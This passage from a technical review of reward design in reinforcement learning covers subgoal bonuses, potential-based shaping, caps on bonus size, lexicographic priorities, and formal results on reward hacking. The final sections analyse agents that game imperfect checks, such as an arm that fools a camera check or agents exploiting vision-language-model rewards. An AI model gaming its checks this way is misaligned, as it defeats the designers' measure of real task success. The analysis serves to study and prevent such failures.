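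Marklund and colleagues also explain the result geometrically, representing each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. When ε = 1/15, no policy can spend more than 1/17 of its time at the goal, but one can spend all of its time at the subgoal. The possible policies therefore form a flat triangle, with "stay at the subgoal" at one corner and "always move" at another, only slightly above the base. Because the triangle is so flat, a slight change in the reward's direction is enough to make "stay at the subgoal" the best policy instead of "always move".

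### When the trap is likely

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a task vulnerable to conflation:

- Some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

In Montezuma's Revenge, completing the level ended the game, so the agent could do it only once, but it could stay on the ladder indefinitely.

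They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient may start by resisting a compulsion for a minute, then gradually resist it for longer. If the AI earns reward for each short period of resistance and nothing more once the patient has recovered, it may keep asking for short periods and never progress to longer ones.

In many tasks with subgoals, the agent can collect the task reward only once by design, because the episode ends when it reaches the goal. For example, a robot can leave through the exit only once, but it can pass through a doorway on the way many times. The designer usually has more control over whether the subgoal reward can be collected repeatedly, and can choose whether to give the doorway bonus on every visit.

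Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, which Marklund and colleagues built to show the effect. They leave a general theorem for complex environments to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The two properties are therefore a plausible but unproven guide to where the problem will occur.

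The theorem also uses average reward over an endless task, so a bonus that the agent can collect only once has no effect. Discounting weakens the trap but does not remove it. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the threshold at the subgoal from 1.25 to about 1.43, and a factor of 0.9 raises it to about 3.

A time limit makes more difference, because an agent that knows when the episode will end can stay at the subgoal until just before then and move to the goal. It loses 1 for every step it waits but still collects the 20. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses in tasks that end can favour longer episodes and make the agent delay finishing.

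### Charging the agent for leaving

All these loops depend on a reward for reaching a state, or being in it, without a matching penalty for leaving. Klassen illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a short line of positions that leads to a goal. Each move carries a penalty of 1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and there is no discounting.

Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. The bicycle can repeat this indefinitely and eventually collect more than 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away from the goal, a move back gives −4. Going forward and back then gives −2, the same as before the designer changed the reward.

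Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on how the task ends, the same policies are best with and without this extra reward.

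The extra rewards largely cancel out over an episode. For three steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

= γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps, the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The extra reward therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

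For a subgoal such as a doorway, the designer might use a potential of 10 in the doorway and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives 9.9 when it enters, loses 0.1 for each step it waits there, and loses 10 when it leaves. If it enters and leaves on the next step, the total, discounted to the moment it entered, is

9.9 − 0.99 × 10 = 0

The total is also zero if the agent waits before leaving, so it cannot profit from going in and out.

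This method also removes the incentive to stay at the subgoal in the three-state example. With no discounting, an agent that stays there gets no extra reward because the potential does not change, so its average reward remains −1.

The effect of the value function V\* depends on how the designer uses it. If the designer uses V\* as the reward itself, which is conflation with β = 1, the agent stays at the subgoal forever. But if the designer uses V\* as a shaping potential, it is ideal. Klassen explains that the best policy's value in the shaped task is then zero in every state, which makes learning easy because the agent can choose each action by its immediate reward.

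Designers do not know V\* in advance, but they can use a rough estimate. Ng and colleagues tried this in a grid world where each step gave a reward of −1 and each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that the agent would get about 0.8 units closer to the goal per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential.

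*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that even a potential based on an incorrect estimate leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as long as the potential is zero wherever an episode can end. A poor potential can still slow learning by sending the agent the wrong way at first.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why potential-based rewards affect only learning. A learner with these rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with the potentials added to its initial value estimates. Sutton and Barto's advice to give the agent an initial guess at the value of each state is therefore much the same as potential-based shaping.

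Potential-based shaping can give an agent extra reward at every step of a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common misunderstanding that it cannot. For example, when γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of −10 receives 0.1 at every step. Over an endless run, these rewards have a discounted total of 10. The agent would receive the same 10 at once if it moved to a state with a potential of 0, so it gains nothing by staying.

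*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that an added reward must be potential-based to guarantee that the best policy stays the same in every task. Any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. Such knowledge can be enough in practice. For example, a game may have a fixed number of food pellets, which limits how often the agent can collect a reward for eating one.

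### Subgoals the agent completes in order

A potential that is high only in the doorway has an obvious disadvantage. The agent loses the reward as soon as it moves on, even if it is heading towards the exit. Ng and colleagues used a better design for a grid world in which the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. They expanded the state to record which flags the agent already had, and set the potential to

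Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags the agent has picked up and t is an estimate of the number of steps the task takes.

With t = 40, for example, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, reaching −4 after the fourth. There is no discounting, so the agent receives an extra reward of 8 for each flag. It keeps its flags when it moves on, so it never loses the 8, and it can't collect the same flag twice. If the potential at the goal is 0, the agent receives a final 4 when it arrives, for a total of 36 in extra reward.

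Up to that point, this looks like an ordinary one-time bonus for each subgoal. The two differ if the agent can skip the flags and go straight to the goal. Under potential-based shaping, an agent that does so receives the whole 36 on the last step, so picking up flags gives it no advantage. A plain bonus of 8 per flag would give it 32 for picking up all four. With a penalty of 1 per step, it would take a detour of up to 31 extra steps to collect them.

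A one-time bonus therefore prevents endless loops but can still change which route is best, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* also notes. It is harmless if every route the agent might reasonably take earns the same bonuses, as every completed episode does in the grid world with compulsory flags.

### Where the episode ends

The cancellation leaves the potential of the last state, γᵀΦ(s_T). In an endless task this term disappears, but most training episodes end after a limited number of steps. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the 1999 result covers endless tasks and tasks with an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Grześ (2017) analyzed episodes of limited length in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

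In his example, the agent can end the episode in either of two states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent's current state has a potential of 0. With shaping, the two choices are worth

1,000γ and 100 + 10γ

The agent makes the wrong choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The shaping reward has the correct form, but it adds the potential of the state where the agent stops and never subtracts it.

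Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. In the example, the two choices are then worth 0 and 100. He had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward for the final move to zero, but this does not work because the agent would keep the potential of the second-to-last state, which would only move the problem back one step.

His rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. The state the agent is in at the cutoff counts as the last one, so its potential must be zero for that episode, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in other episodes. Ignoring this may cause only a small error in long episodes with discounting. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) uses a limit of 324 steps, at which point the leftover term is at most γ³²⁴ times the largest potential, or just under 4% of it when γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the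 leftover term does not shrink.

Setting the final potential to zero can mislead an agent that is still learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* analyses a navigation task with lava, where the potential is minus the remaining distance to the goal divided by the initial distance. Halfway to the goal, the potential is −0.5. If the agent steps into the lava there, the episode ends and the potential rises to 0, so the agent receives an extra 0.5. An ordinary step towards the goal gives it at most 0.12.

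Over the whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task reward distinguishes the two outcomes, and the best policy is still to avoid the lava. But dying brings a large immediate reward, which can mislead an agent that has not yet learned the long-term consequences. Ng and colleagues' guarantee applies to the optimal policy and does not ensure that the agent learns it quickly or behaves sensibly while learning.

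### Why shaping cannot replace the subtask bonus

Yan and Lipton's bonus κ is closely related to potential-based shaping, but it breaks Grześ's rule. Suppose there is no discounting, and a low-level policy has a potential of κ at its subgoal and 0 everywhere else. When the policy starts away from the subgoal, its shaping rewards over the subtask add up to κ if it ends on the subgoal and 0 otherwise, which is exactly what it receives from Yan and Lipton's bonus. The policy can keep κ because the designer deliberately omits the reset to zero that Grześ's rule requires when the subtask ends.

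Resetting the potential would defeat the purpose of the bonus. In the earlier example with two routes, a bonus of 1,000 makes the low-level policy take the reliable route A. Resetting the potential at the end of the subtask would subtract this bonus, leaving only the task reward to determine the choice. The policy would then take route B, which is less reliable but gives more task reward, however large κ was.

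In that example, route B is better for the whole task. But a low-level policy trained only on the task reward within its subtask would still take route B even if missing the subgoal ruined everything that followed. It needs some reward for where it ends up, which potential-based shaping cannot provide when the final potential is zero.

Giving κ only on the last step of a subtask prevents the robot from collecting it repeatedly within that subtask. A robot that walks in and out of a doorway gets no more than one that arrives once and stays. If the robot received κ for every step it spent in the doorway, arriving at step 4 of a 10-step subtask would bring seven bonuses, while arriving at step 10 would bring one. This would strongly favor rushing, even through penalty cells.

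An agent that can collect a bonus only once per subtask may still collect it several times per episode. Suppose that each subtask ends when the robot reaches the chosen doorway, and that the high-level policy also receives the bonus κ. The policy could choose the doorway where the robot is already standing, collect κ without moving, and choose the same doorway again. Yan and Lipton avoid this by fixing the number of subtasks and excluding κ from the high-level policy's task reward.

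An agent with only one level has no such separation. To give it a plain bonus only once per episode, the designer has to include in the state which subgoals the agent has already reached, as in the grid world with flags. Otherwise, the reward depends on the agent's history as well as its current state, so the task is no longer a Markov decision process in those states.

With such a record, the size of the bonus limits how long it can delay the agent. In the example with the goal fifty steps away, a single bonus of 0.1 would justify a delay of at most 17 steps. But if the agent can collect the same bonus every ten steps, it never goes to the goal.

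## Caps, constraints and priorities for choosing the constant

A subgoal reward must be large enough that the agent learns to reach its subgoals reliably enough, but small enough that the agent does not give up task return to collect it. Designers seldom know either limit in advance, and sometimes the lower limit is above the upper one, so no constant satisfies both.

### Missing and late rewards

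Some tasks are too hard to learn unless the subgoals are rewarded. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* tested this in a grid world where four agents have to get past coloured laser beams to reach the exits. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. The reward is 1 for collecting a gem or reaching an exit and −1 for a death, which also ends the episode. There is no reward for getting past a laser, although this step is essential.

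Two of the methods tested, MASER and HAVEN, are designed to find and use subgoals. After 4 million steps, neither did better than VDN, a general method that does not use subgoals and had failed to complete this task in earlier work. When the agents also received a reward for crossing each laser, all the methods learned to complete the task. The paper's explanation is that methods like MASER, which looks for subgoals among states with a high expected return, cannot identify a subgoal that no reward indicates.

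A second experiment, with two lasers, delayed the crossing reward by up to four steps. The total reward stayed the same, but the agents learned better policies when the delay was shorter. Yan and Lipton's rule may have a similar drawback, because it gives the bonus only on the last step of a subtask. A robot that reaches its door on step 4 of 10 has to wait six steps for the bonus, which could slow learning.

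These experiments didn't vary the size of the subgoal reward, so they show that some may be needed but not how much. The minimum also depends on the bonus's purpose. A bonus that only has to guide learning can be small, but one that has to make arrival certain must exceed the threshold C.

### A cap on the whole episode

If an agent receives the task reward and subgoal rewards as one sum, the subgoal rewards it can collect in an episode must total less than the smallest task gain they could displace.

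To derive it, let G(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, and let B(π) be the subgoal reward it collects, which is at least 0 and at most B_max. Let π\* be a policy with the highest task return, and let δ be the smallest amount by which any worse policy falls short of it. If B_max is below δ, then for every worse policy π

G(π\*) + B(π\*) ≥ G(π\*) ≥ G(π) + δ > G(π) + B_max ≥ G(π) + B(π)

The agent therefore never prefers a worse policy, and the bonuses only break ties between policies that are equally good for the task. If there are n subgoals and the agent can collect each bonus m times, the cap on a single bonus is

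κ < δ / (n × m)

Suppose a robot loses 1 point of reward for every step and passes up to four doorways, each with a one-time bonus. Two routes of different lengths differ by at least 1 in task return, so each bonus has to be below 0.25 to ensure that the bonuses can't make a longer route score higher than a shorter one.

To use the cap, a designer has to know how often the agent can collect each bonus and the gap δ between the returns of the best and second-best policies. The number of collections is easy to control if the state records which subgoals the agent has reached. If the agent can collect a bonus without limit and there is no discounting, no positive constant meets the cap. The gap is harder to find because it depends on the best policy's return, and it may be tiny in random environments. It exists if the agent has finitely many deterministic policies, but it may not exist for a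 neural network, which can change its behaviour by arbitrarily small amounts.

Even without δ, the designer can limit how much task return the agent loses. A policy that maximises the sum of task return and bonuses can fall short of the best task return by no more than the bonuses it gains, which total at most B_max. A designer willing to lose 5% of the best task return can set B_max to that amount.

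The cap is often much stricter than necessary because it is set for the worst case, in which a bad policy collects every bonus and a good one collects none. In the earlier example with two routes, where the better route B missed the subgoal 1% of the time, the gap in task return was at least 5.6. The cap would therefore limit the bonus for that subtask to 5.6, although the low-level policy takes the better route at any bonus below 600.

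Yan and Lipton's bonus breaks the cap by design, which is why it matters that only their low-level policies receive it.

### Conditions for goal-reaching tasks

Zhai and colleagues derived looser conditions for deterministic tasks in which the agent can visit each subgoal only once per episode. If every route to the goal passes through all the subgoals in the same order, a positive bonus of any size leaves the shortest route optimal. All routes then collect the same bonuses, and discounting increases the advantage of arriving early.

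If different routes pass through different subgoals, the ratio between the goal reward M and the bonus κ matters. Zhai and colleagues wanted the agent to head for the nearest subgoal whenever it cannot reach the goal directly, because a planning algorithm then has to look only as far as the next subgoal. Their published condition has two cases, one of which describes an empty range, apparently by mistake. Their argument supports the following version, where h is the minimum number of steps between subgoals:

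M/κ < (1 − γ) / γ^(1+h), provided that γ + γ^h ≤ 1

With γ = 0.5 and h = 3, the bonus must exceed an eighth of the goal reward. With γ = 0.9, the condition applies only if the subgoals are at least 22 steps apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zhai and colleagues found that agents also learned successfully under broader conditions.

This condition sets a lower limit on the bonus, but a large bonus has a drawback. Zhai and colleagues measured this drawback in a maze with three routes to the goal, each behind locked doors. The agent received a reward of 2 for each key it picked up and each door it opened. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. One set of agents trained with a goal reward of 10 and another with a goal reward of 1,000, both with a discount factor of 0.9.

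After 350 episodes, every agent in both sets reached the goal. After 3,150 episodes, the agents with a goal reward of 10 had settled on a 24-step route that earned 12 in bonuses, while those with a goal reward of 1,000 took 12.2 steps on average and collected about 4.5 in bonuses. With the smaller goal reward, the bonuses determined which route the agents took to the goal.

The cap explains the difference. If the agent arrives on step 13 instead of step 12, the discounted goal reward falls by 0.31 when M is 10 and by 31 when M is 1,000. Even if the agent could collect bonuses for four doors and four keys, they would total only 16. Therefore, only the design with a goal reward of 1,000 meets the cap.

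Zhai and colleagues' theory does not cover subgoals that the agent can revisit. They advise designers to keep rewards for such subgoals small, because repeated bonuses can trap an agent, and they cite OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 as an example. That agent earned 5 for winning, 0.006 for gaining gold, between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, and 6 for destroying a barracks. Destroying one barracks earned more than winning, which breaks the cap by a wide margin. This was probably tolerable because a team has to destroy a series of towers before it can attack the enemy's base, so much of the bonus came from steps that winning required.

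### Rewards that rise towards the goal

A designer who already knows how the agent should behave can compute suitable rewards. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, start from a target policy that gives the right action in every state. Their method uses linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. It chooses rewards between −1 and 1 so that the right action in each state beats every other action by the widest possible margin.

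The same margin has to hold at a second, lower discount factor. An agent can then identify the right action without looking far ahead, which tends to make learning faster. Sowerby and colleagues define a reward's subjective discount as the lowest discount factor at which the target policy stays optimal.

One experiment tested subgoal rewards on a chain of 60 states, which the agent had to walk from one end to the other. Every third state was a subgoal, making 19 in total. The goal gave a reward of 1 and ordinary states gave −1. One design gave −0.7 at every subgoal, while another used the linear program's rewards, which rose gradually towards the goal. The agent's discount factor was 0.95. The subjective discount was about 0.95 for the constant rewards and 0.82 for the rising ones.

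The agent learned much faster with the rising rewards. With the constant rewards, it learned more slowly than with no subgoal rewards at all.

A subgoal reward of −0.7 was close to the upper limit. At the first subgoal, the agent could collect this reward on every second step by stepping away and back. If it walked forward, it would reach a new subgoal only on every third step. The only reason to walk forward is the goal, which is 56 steps away and heavily discounted. At a discount factor of 0.95, walking forward is better only if the subgoal reward is below about −0.67. Rewards that rise along the chain give the agent a reason to keep moving, because the next subgoal is worth more than the current one.

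Sowerby and colleagues also let the program set a separate reward for every state. It kept all the rewards before the goal negative so that the agent would not favor them over the goal.

The method guarantees that the target policy is optimal, but the designer must already know that policy and all transition probabilities. A designer with this information hardly needs reinforcement learning, so the method is more useful for studying what makes a reward good. Such rewards were rare in a small grid world with lava, where Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random reward functions and only 5,000 made the target policy optimal.

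### Penalties above a finite threshold

The closest parallel to C comes from control engineering, where designers often add a large penalty for failures such as a crash. *Safe Value Functions* studies deterministic systems where failure follows within a bounded time once it is unavoidable. It proves that, for any penalty above some finite threshold, the best controller avoids failure whenever it can and earns the most task reward among all controllers that do so. C is meant to work the same way, with reaching a subgoal in place of avoiding failure.

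When time passes in discrete steps, a penalty is large enough if it exceeds

p\* = [ R_U × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

The symbols have the following meanings:

- T is the longest time that can pass between the moment failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself.
- R_U is the highest reward per step during that time.
- R_out is the highest reward for an action after which failure is unavoidable, and R_in is the lowest reward for an action that keeps failure avoidable.
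- V_min is the lowest value of any state from which the agent can still avoid failure.

The division by γ^T has the largest effect. Suppose γ is 0.9, R_U and R_out are 1, and R_in and V_min are 0. A penalty of 23 is enough if failure comes within 10 steps, but the formula gives 253 if failure can take 30 steps. When the agent makes the decision that leads to failure, it discounts a late penalty heavily, so penalising the earliest sign of failure allows a smaller penalty.

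The threshold also depends on how far the task reward conflicts with safety. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching a stable orbit, any positive penalty was enough. A reward of 1 for being near the right distance, regardless of speed, raised the required penalty to 111. A designer who finds that only a very large constant works could therefore check whether the task reward encourages the wrong behaviour.

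Very large penalties cause practical problems, such as poor exploration and numerical errors, so the paper recommends the smallest penalty that is large enough. The proof does not cover random environments or controllers with a limited number of parameters, such as neural networks. The earlier robot example, where a single parameter controlled both shortcuts, shows how a threshold can fail to exist for such controllers.

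A penalty also cannot reliably enforce a risk limit greater than zero. In another of the paper's examples, a safe action earns nothing, while a risky action earns 1 but leads to failure. The limit allows the agent to take the risky action up to 10% of the time. The agent always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so the agent has no reason to choose one that uses the permitted risk correctly. A designer who wants a robot to reach its subgoal in at least 95% of attempts has the same problem, because there may be no bonus that makes meeting this target the robot's only best choice.

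### Adjusting the bonus during training

A designer can let the weight change with the agent's results instead of fixing it in advance. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) did this in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* for a bonus given for visiting unfamiliar states. Such bonuses help in games where the score rarely changes, but can distract the agent in others. They differ from subgoal rewards, but balancing them against the task reward poses the same problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method might work for other extra rewards.

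Their method, EIPO, maximises the sum of both rewards under the constraint that the agent's task return must equal the highest possible task return. That maximum is unknown, so they train a second policy on the task reward alone and use it for comparison. The main policy maximises

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

If the main policy earns less task reward than the comparison policy, α rises, which reduces the relative weight of the bonus. If it earns more, α falls.

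Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO in a small maze. The agent earned 1 for every step it spent at a location at the top, while objects that kept changing position made the corridor at the bottom seem new. The corridor distracted an agent with a fixed bonus, which did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell during the first half a million steps, while the agent was exploring, and rose after about a million steps, once the agent had found the task reward.

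They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games by estimating the probability that one method would outperform another, where 0.5 means no advantage. Against an agent trained on the task reward alone, the fixed bonus scored 0.49 and EIPO scored 0.65. EIPO also did better than a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule, scoring 0.59 against it.

If the agent met the constraint exactly, the bonus could not lower its task return. EIPO only approximates this guarantee, because the comparison policy is still learning and may be poor. If that policy has found no task reward, the constraint does not restrict the bonus. This is useful early in training, but it offers no protection if the agent never finds the reward. Chen and colleagues also obtained less consistent gains with a different novelty bonus, possibly because EIPO's settings needed adjusting.

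An agent can also learn the bonus. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, trained a neural network to produce a bonus for each state and action. The policy learns from the sum of this bonus and the task reward. After each policy update, the algorithm estimates how a small change in the bonus would have altered the policy, and how that would have affected the task return. It then adjusts the bonus to increase the task return alone.

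Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games. It outperformed an agent without extra reward in all of them, and by more than 10% in nine. In five simulated robot tasks where the task reward arrived only every 20 steps, the method improved performance in four and worsened it in the fifth. In three of these five tasks, a policy trained only on the learned reward did about as well as one trained on the sum of the learned and task rewards.

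The extra reward is trained to increase the task return, so one that reduced the return should not last, but the fifth robot task shows that this is not guaranteed. The algorithm looks only one policy update ahead, so it could favour a reward that helps now and causes problems later. Zheng and colleagues also still had to choose a weight for the extra reward, so they tried six values, from 0.003 to 0.05, in each Atari game and reported the best results.

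### Which objective comes first

A designer can avoid choosing a constant by ranking the objectives. In a lexicographic ordering, the agent compares policies by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties.

A very large subgoal reward has almost the same effect as a lexicographic ordering that puts the subgoal first. A very small subgoal reward puts the task first, because the bonus only breaks ties. Intermediate values allow compromises, as the earlier example shows if the low-level policy has a third route:

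| Route | Task reward | Chance of reaching the subgoal | Best for the low level when κ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100% | above 5,000 |
| B | 8 | 99% | below 111 |
| Third route | 7 | 99.9% | between 111 and 5,000 |

Putting the subgoal first selects route A, and putting the task reward within the subtask first selects route B. Neither ordering selects the third route, although it would be the best for the whole task if missing the subgoal reduced the agent's reward later in the episode by 1,000. The third route would then be worth 7 − 1 = 6, compared with 2 for route A and 8 − 10 = −2 for route B.

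Putting the return of the whole task first would select the right route, but the low-level policy would then need an estimate of how much missing the subgoal reduces later return. The stopping values that Sutton and colleagues used provide one. EIPO's constraint also puts the whole task first, since it lets the agent pursue the bonus only among policies with the highest task return. Putting the subgoal first makes sense when a miss would be disastrous, or when the high-level policy can plan only if the end state of each subtask is predictable.

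Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms for learning under such orderings. One version keeps a separate value estimate for each objective. In each state, it finds the actions whose value for the top objective is within a tolerance τ of the best. Among these, it keeps those within τ of the best for the second objective, and so on.

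This method provably converges to the best policy under the ordering if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and τ is smaller than any difference between two action values. A designer usually cannot know this difference in advance. With a larger τ, the agent may sacrifice some of the top objective, but the eventual loss is at most τ/(1 − γ). For τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1.

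Unlike a fixed constraint, the ordering does not require the designer to know what the agent can achieve. If the agent can reach a subgoal at most 90% of the time, no policy satisfies a requirement of 95%, but the ordering leads to a policy that reaches the subgoal 90% of the time. However, the guarantee from Skalse and colleagues applies only to the final policy, so the agent may neglect the top objective while it is learning.

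*LPPG-RL* (2025) describes a newer method that adjusts the policy directly. While the agent improves on one objective, its results on every more important objective must stay within a set distance of their best values. The designer has to choose these distances instead of κ.

Strict priorities also explain why no single constant works for every task. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. They show that a single number cannot represent such preferences, and that the agent needs a second number to compare options on safety first and then on reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, similarly found that a single reward function cannot express most tasks with several objectives.

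These results are compatible with the existence of C, which only has to be large enough for one environment. If the smallest possible chance of a miss is lower in another environment, C has to be larger there.

### Why the rest of the ranking changes

Most of these methods try to protect the best policy. But training often stops before the agent finds it, so the ranking of the other policies matters too. Suppose an agent can follow three plans, and each subgoal earns a bonus of 1:

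| Plan | Task return | Subgoals reached | Task return plus bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Z | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |

The bonuses total at most 2, well below the gap of 5 between the best plan and the next, so the design meets the cap and X still ranks first. But Z now ranks above Y, even though Z is worse for the task. If the agent never discovers X, it will settle on Z.

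Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when such reversals are possible. They call two reward functions hackable if switching between some pair of policies raises the return under one function and lowers it under the other, and unhackable if no such pair exists. In the example, Y and Z are such a pair, so the sum of task reward and bonuses is hackable with respect to the task reward.

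If the two bonuses totalled less than 0.5, the smallest difference in task return between any two plans, all three plans would keep their order. But an agent that can choose between plans at random has many more policies. Suppose each bonus is only 0.001, and the agent follows X in 9.08% of episodes and Z in the rest. Its average task return is 4.9994, slightly less than Y's. The bonuses add about 0.0018, which raises its total to 5.0012 and ranks it above Y. However small the bonus is, some mixture of X and Z will cause such a reversal.

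Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. When all policies are available, including stochastic ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping meets this condition when it changes every policy's return by the same amount. A subgoal reward violates it if two policies with the same task return collect different amounts of bonus.

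The result still holds if we consider only policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is. But if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable reward function that differs from the task reward in a meaningful way. One way to construct one is to add a subgoal reward that totals less than the smallest nonzero difference in task return between any two of those policies, since it can break ties but never reverse their order.

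Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts every reversal, even between policies that the agent would be very unlikely to try, regardless of how much task return is at stake. In the example with bonuses of 0.001, the reversal lowers the agent's task return by only 0.0006. But larger losses do occur in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxy rewards for nine settings and found that training on them led to reward hacking in five.

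## When the check that a subgoal was reached is wrong

The thresholds and caps so far are based on the assumption that the agent receives its bonus exactly when it reaches its subgoal. Yan and Lipton give the bonus κ if the last state of a subtask equals the goal state, which is easy to test in a maze with numbered squares. Most other tasks rely on a camera, a trained model or a person to detect whether the agent has arrived, and any of them can be wrong. A larger bonus increases what the agent gains from these errors.

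### A shortcut that fools the check

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf and receives a bonus κ if a camera check finds the cup there. When the arm tries to place the cup on the shelf, it succeeds 95% of the time, so its expected bonus is 0.95κ. It can also hold the cup close to the lens so that the cup seems to stand on the shelf, which passes the check every time and earns κ. The expected bonus from holding the cup to the lens is higher by 5 when κ = 100 and by 30 when κ = 600.

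Both bonuses come from the earlier example with five subtasks of 10 steps, where 2·H_h·H_l was 100 and the agent rejected a route that missed 1% of the time only if the bonus was above 600. The arm can earn at most 10 in task reward during a subtask. At κ = 100, it still chooses the honest route if that route earns over 5 more in task reward. At κ = 600, it chooses the shortcut even if the honest route earns the full 10 and the shortcut earns nothing. A designer who raises the bonus to rule out a 1% risk of a miss also makes the expected bonus gained by fooling the camera six times as large.

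In general, let a be the probability that the honest route passes the check, b the higher probability that the shortcut passes it, and Δ the task reward that the agent gives up by taking the shortcut. The agent takes the shortcut if

κ(b − a) > Δ

Since Δ is at most H_l, any bonus above H_l/(b − a) gives the shortcut a higher total reward, regardless of the task reward. In the example, this limit is 10/0.05 = 200. The smallest bonus Yan and Lipton permit, 2·H_h·H_l, exceeds 200 in any episode with more than 10 subtasks.

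Bounding the task reward does not remove the problem, because the gap b − a depends only on the check. If the designer multiplies all task rewards by ten, κ also grows tenfold under Yan and Lipton's formula, and the shortcut keeps the same relative advantage. Even if the honest route were perfectly reliable, both routes would collect the whole bonus, and the arm would take the shortcut at any κ if the shortcut earned slightly more task reward. The algorithm's correction for missed subgoals would not help, because the check would record no misses.

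A smaller bonus limits the damage, but it may be too small for its purpose, which is to make the arm reach the subgoal. If the shortcut reduces task reward by 4, κ must stay below 80 to keep the arm from taking it, but κ may need to be 600 to make arrival certain.

Errors that the agent cannot influence are much less harmful. Suppose the camera overlooks 10% of real arrivals and wrongly accepts 10% of misses, whatever the arm does. If the arm arrives with probability p, its expected bonus is

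κ[0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)] = 0.1κ + 0.8κp

The first term is the same for every policy, so the errors only shrink the bonus to 0.8κ, and the designer can correct for this by raising κ by a quarter. Raising κ would make a systematic error worse. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a check. A better measure is how often the check accepts the behaviour most likely to pass it without reaching the subgoal.

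### Trained models as checks

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied checks of this kind in three game-like environments. Agents followed a written walkthrough, and a vision-language model rewarded them according to how closely their behaviour matched the current instruction. The model's scores stayed high even when Huang and colleagues reversed the recorded behaviour, negated the instruction, or cut out half of a two-part task. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for the easiest matching actions, such as moving in a certain direction, and neglected the ones that needed careful timing. Agents with these rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring.

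Huang and colleagues also compared two simulated checks, one that wrongly accepted failures and one that wrongly rejected successes. Wrong acceptances lowered the final score more. This is consistent with their theory, in which wrong acceptances raise an upper bound on the agent's loss and wrong rejections leave it unchanged. A higher bound does not prove a higher loss, so the experiment is the better evidence. The result makes sense because a wrong acceptance gives the agent a new behaviour to pursue, while an occasional wrong rejection only makes the right behaviour less rewarding. But wrong rejections can do the same damage if they fall mainly on the honest route and widen the gap b − a.

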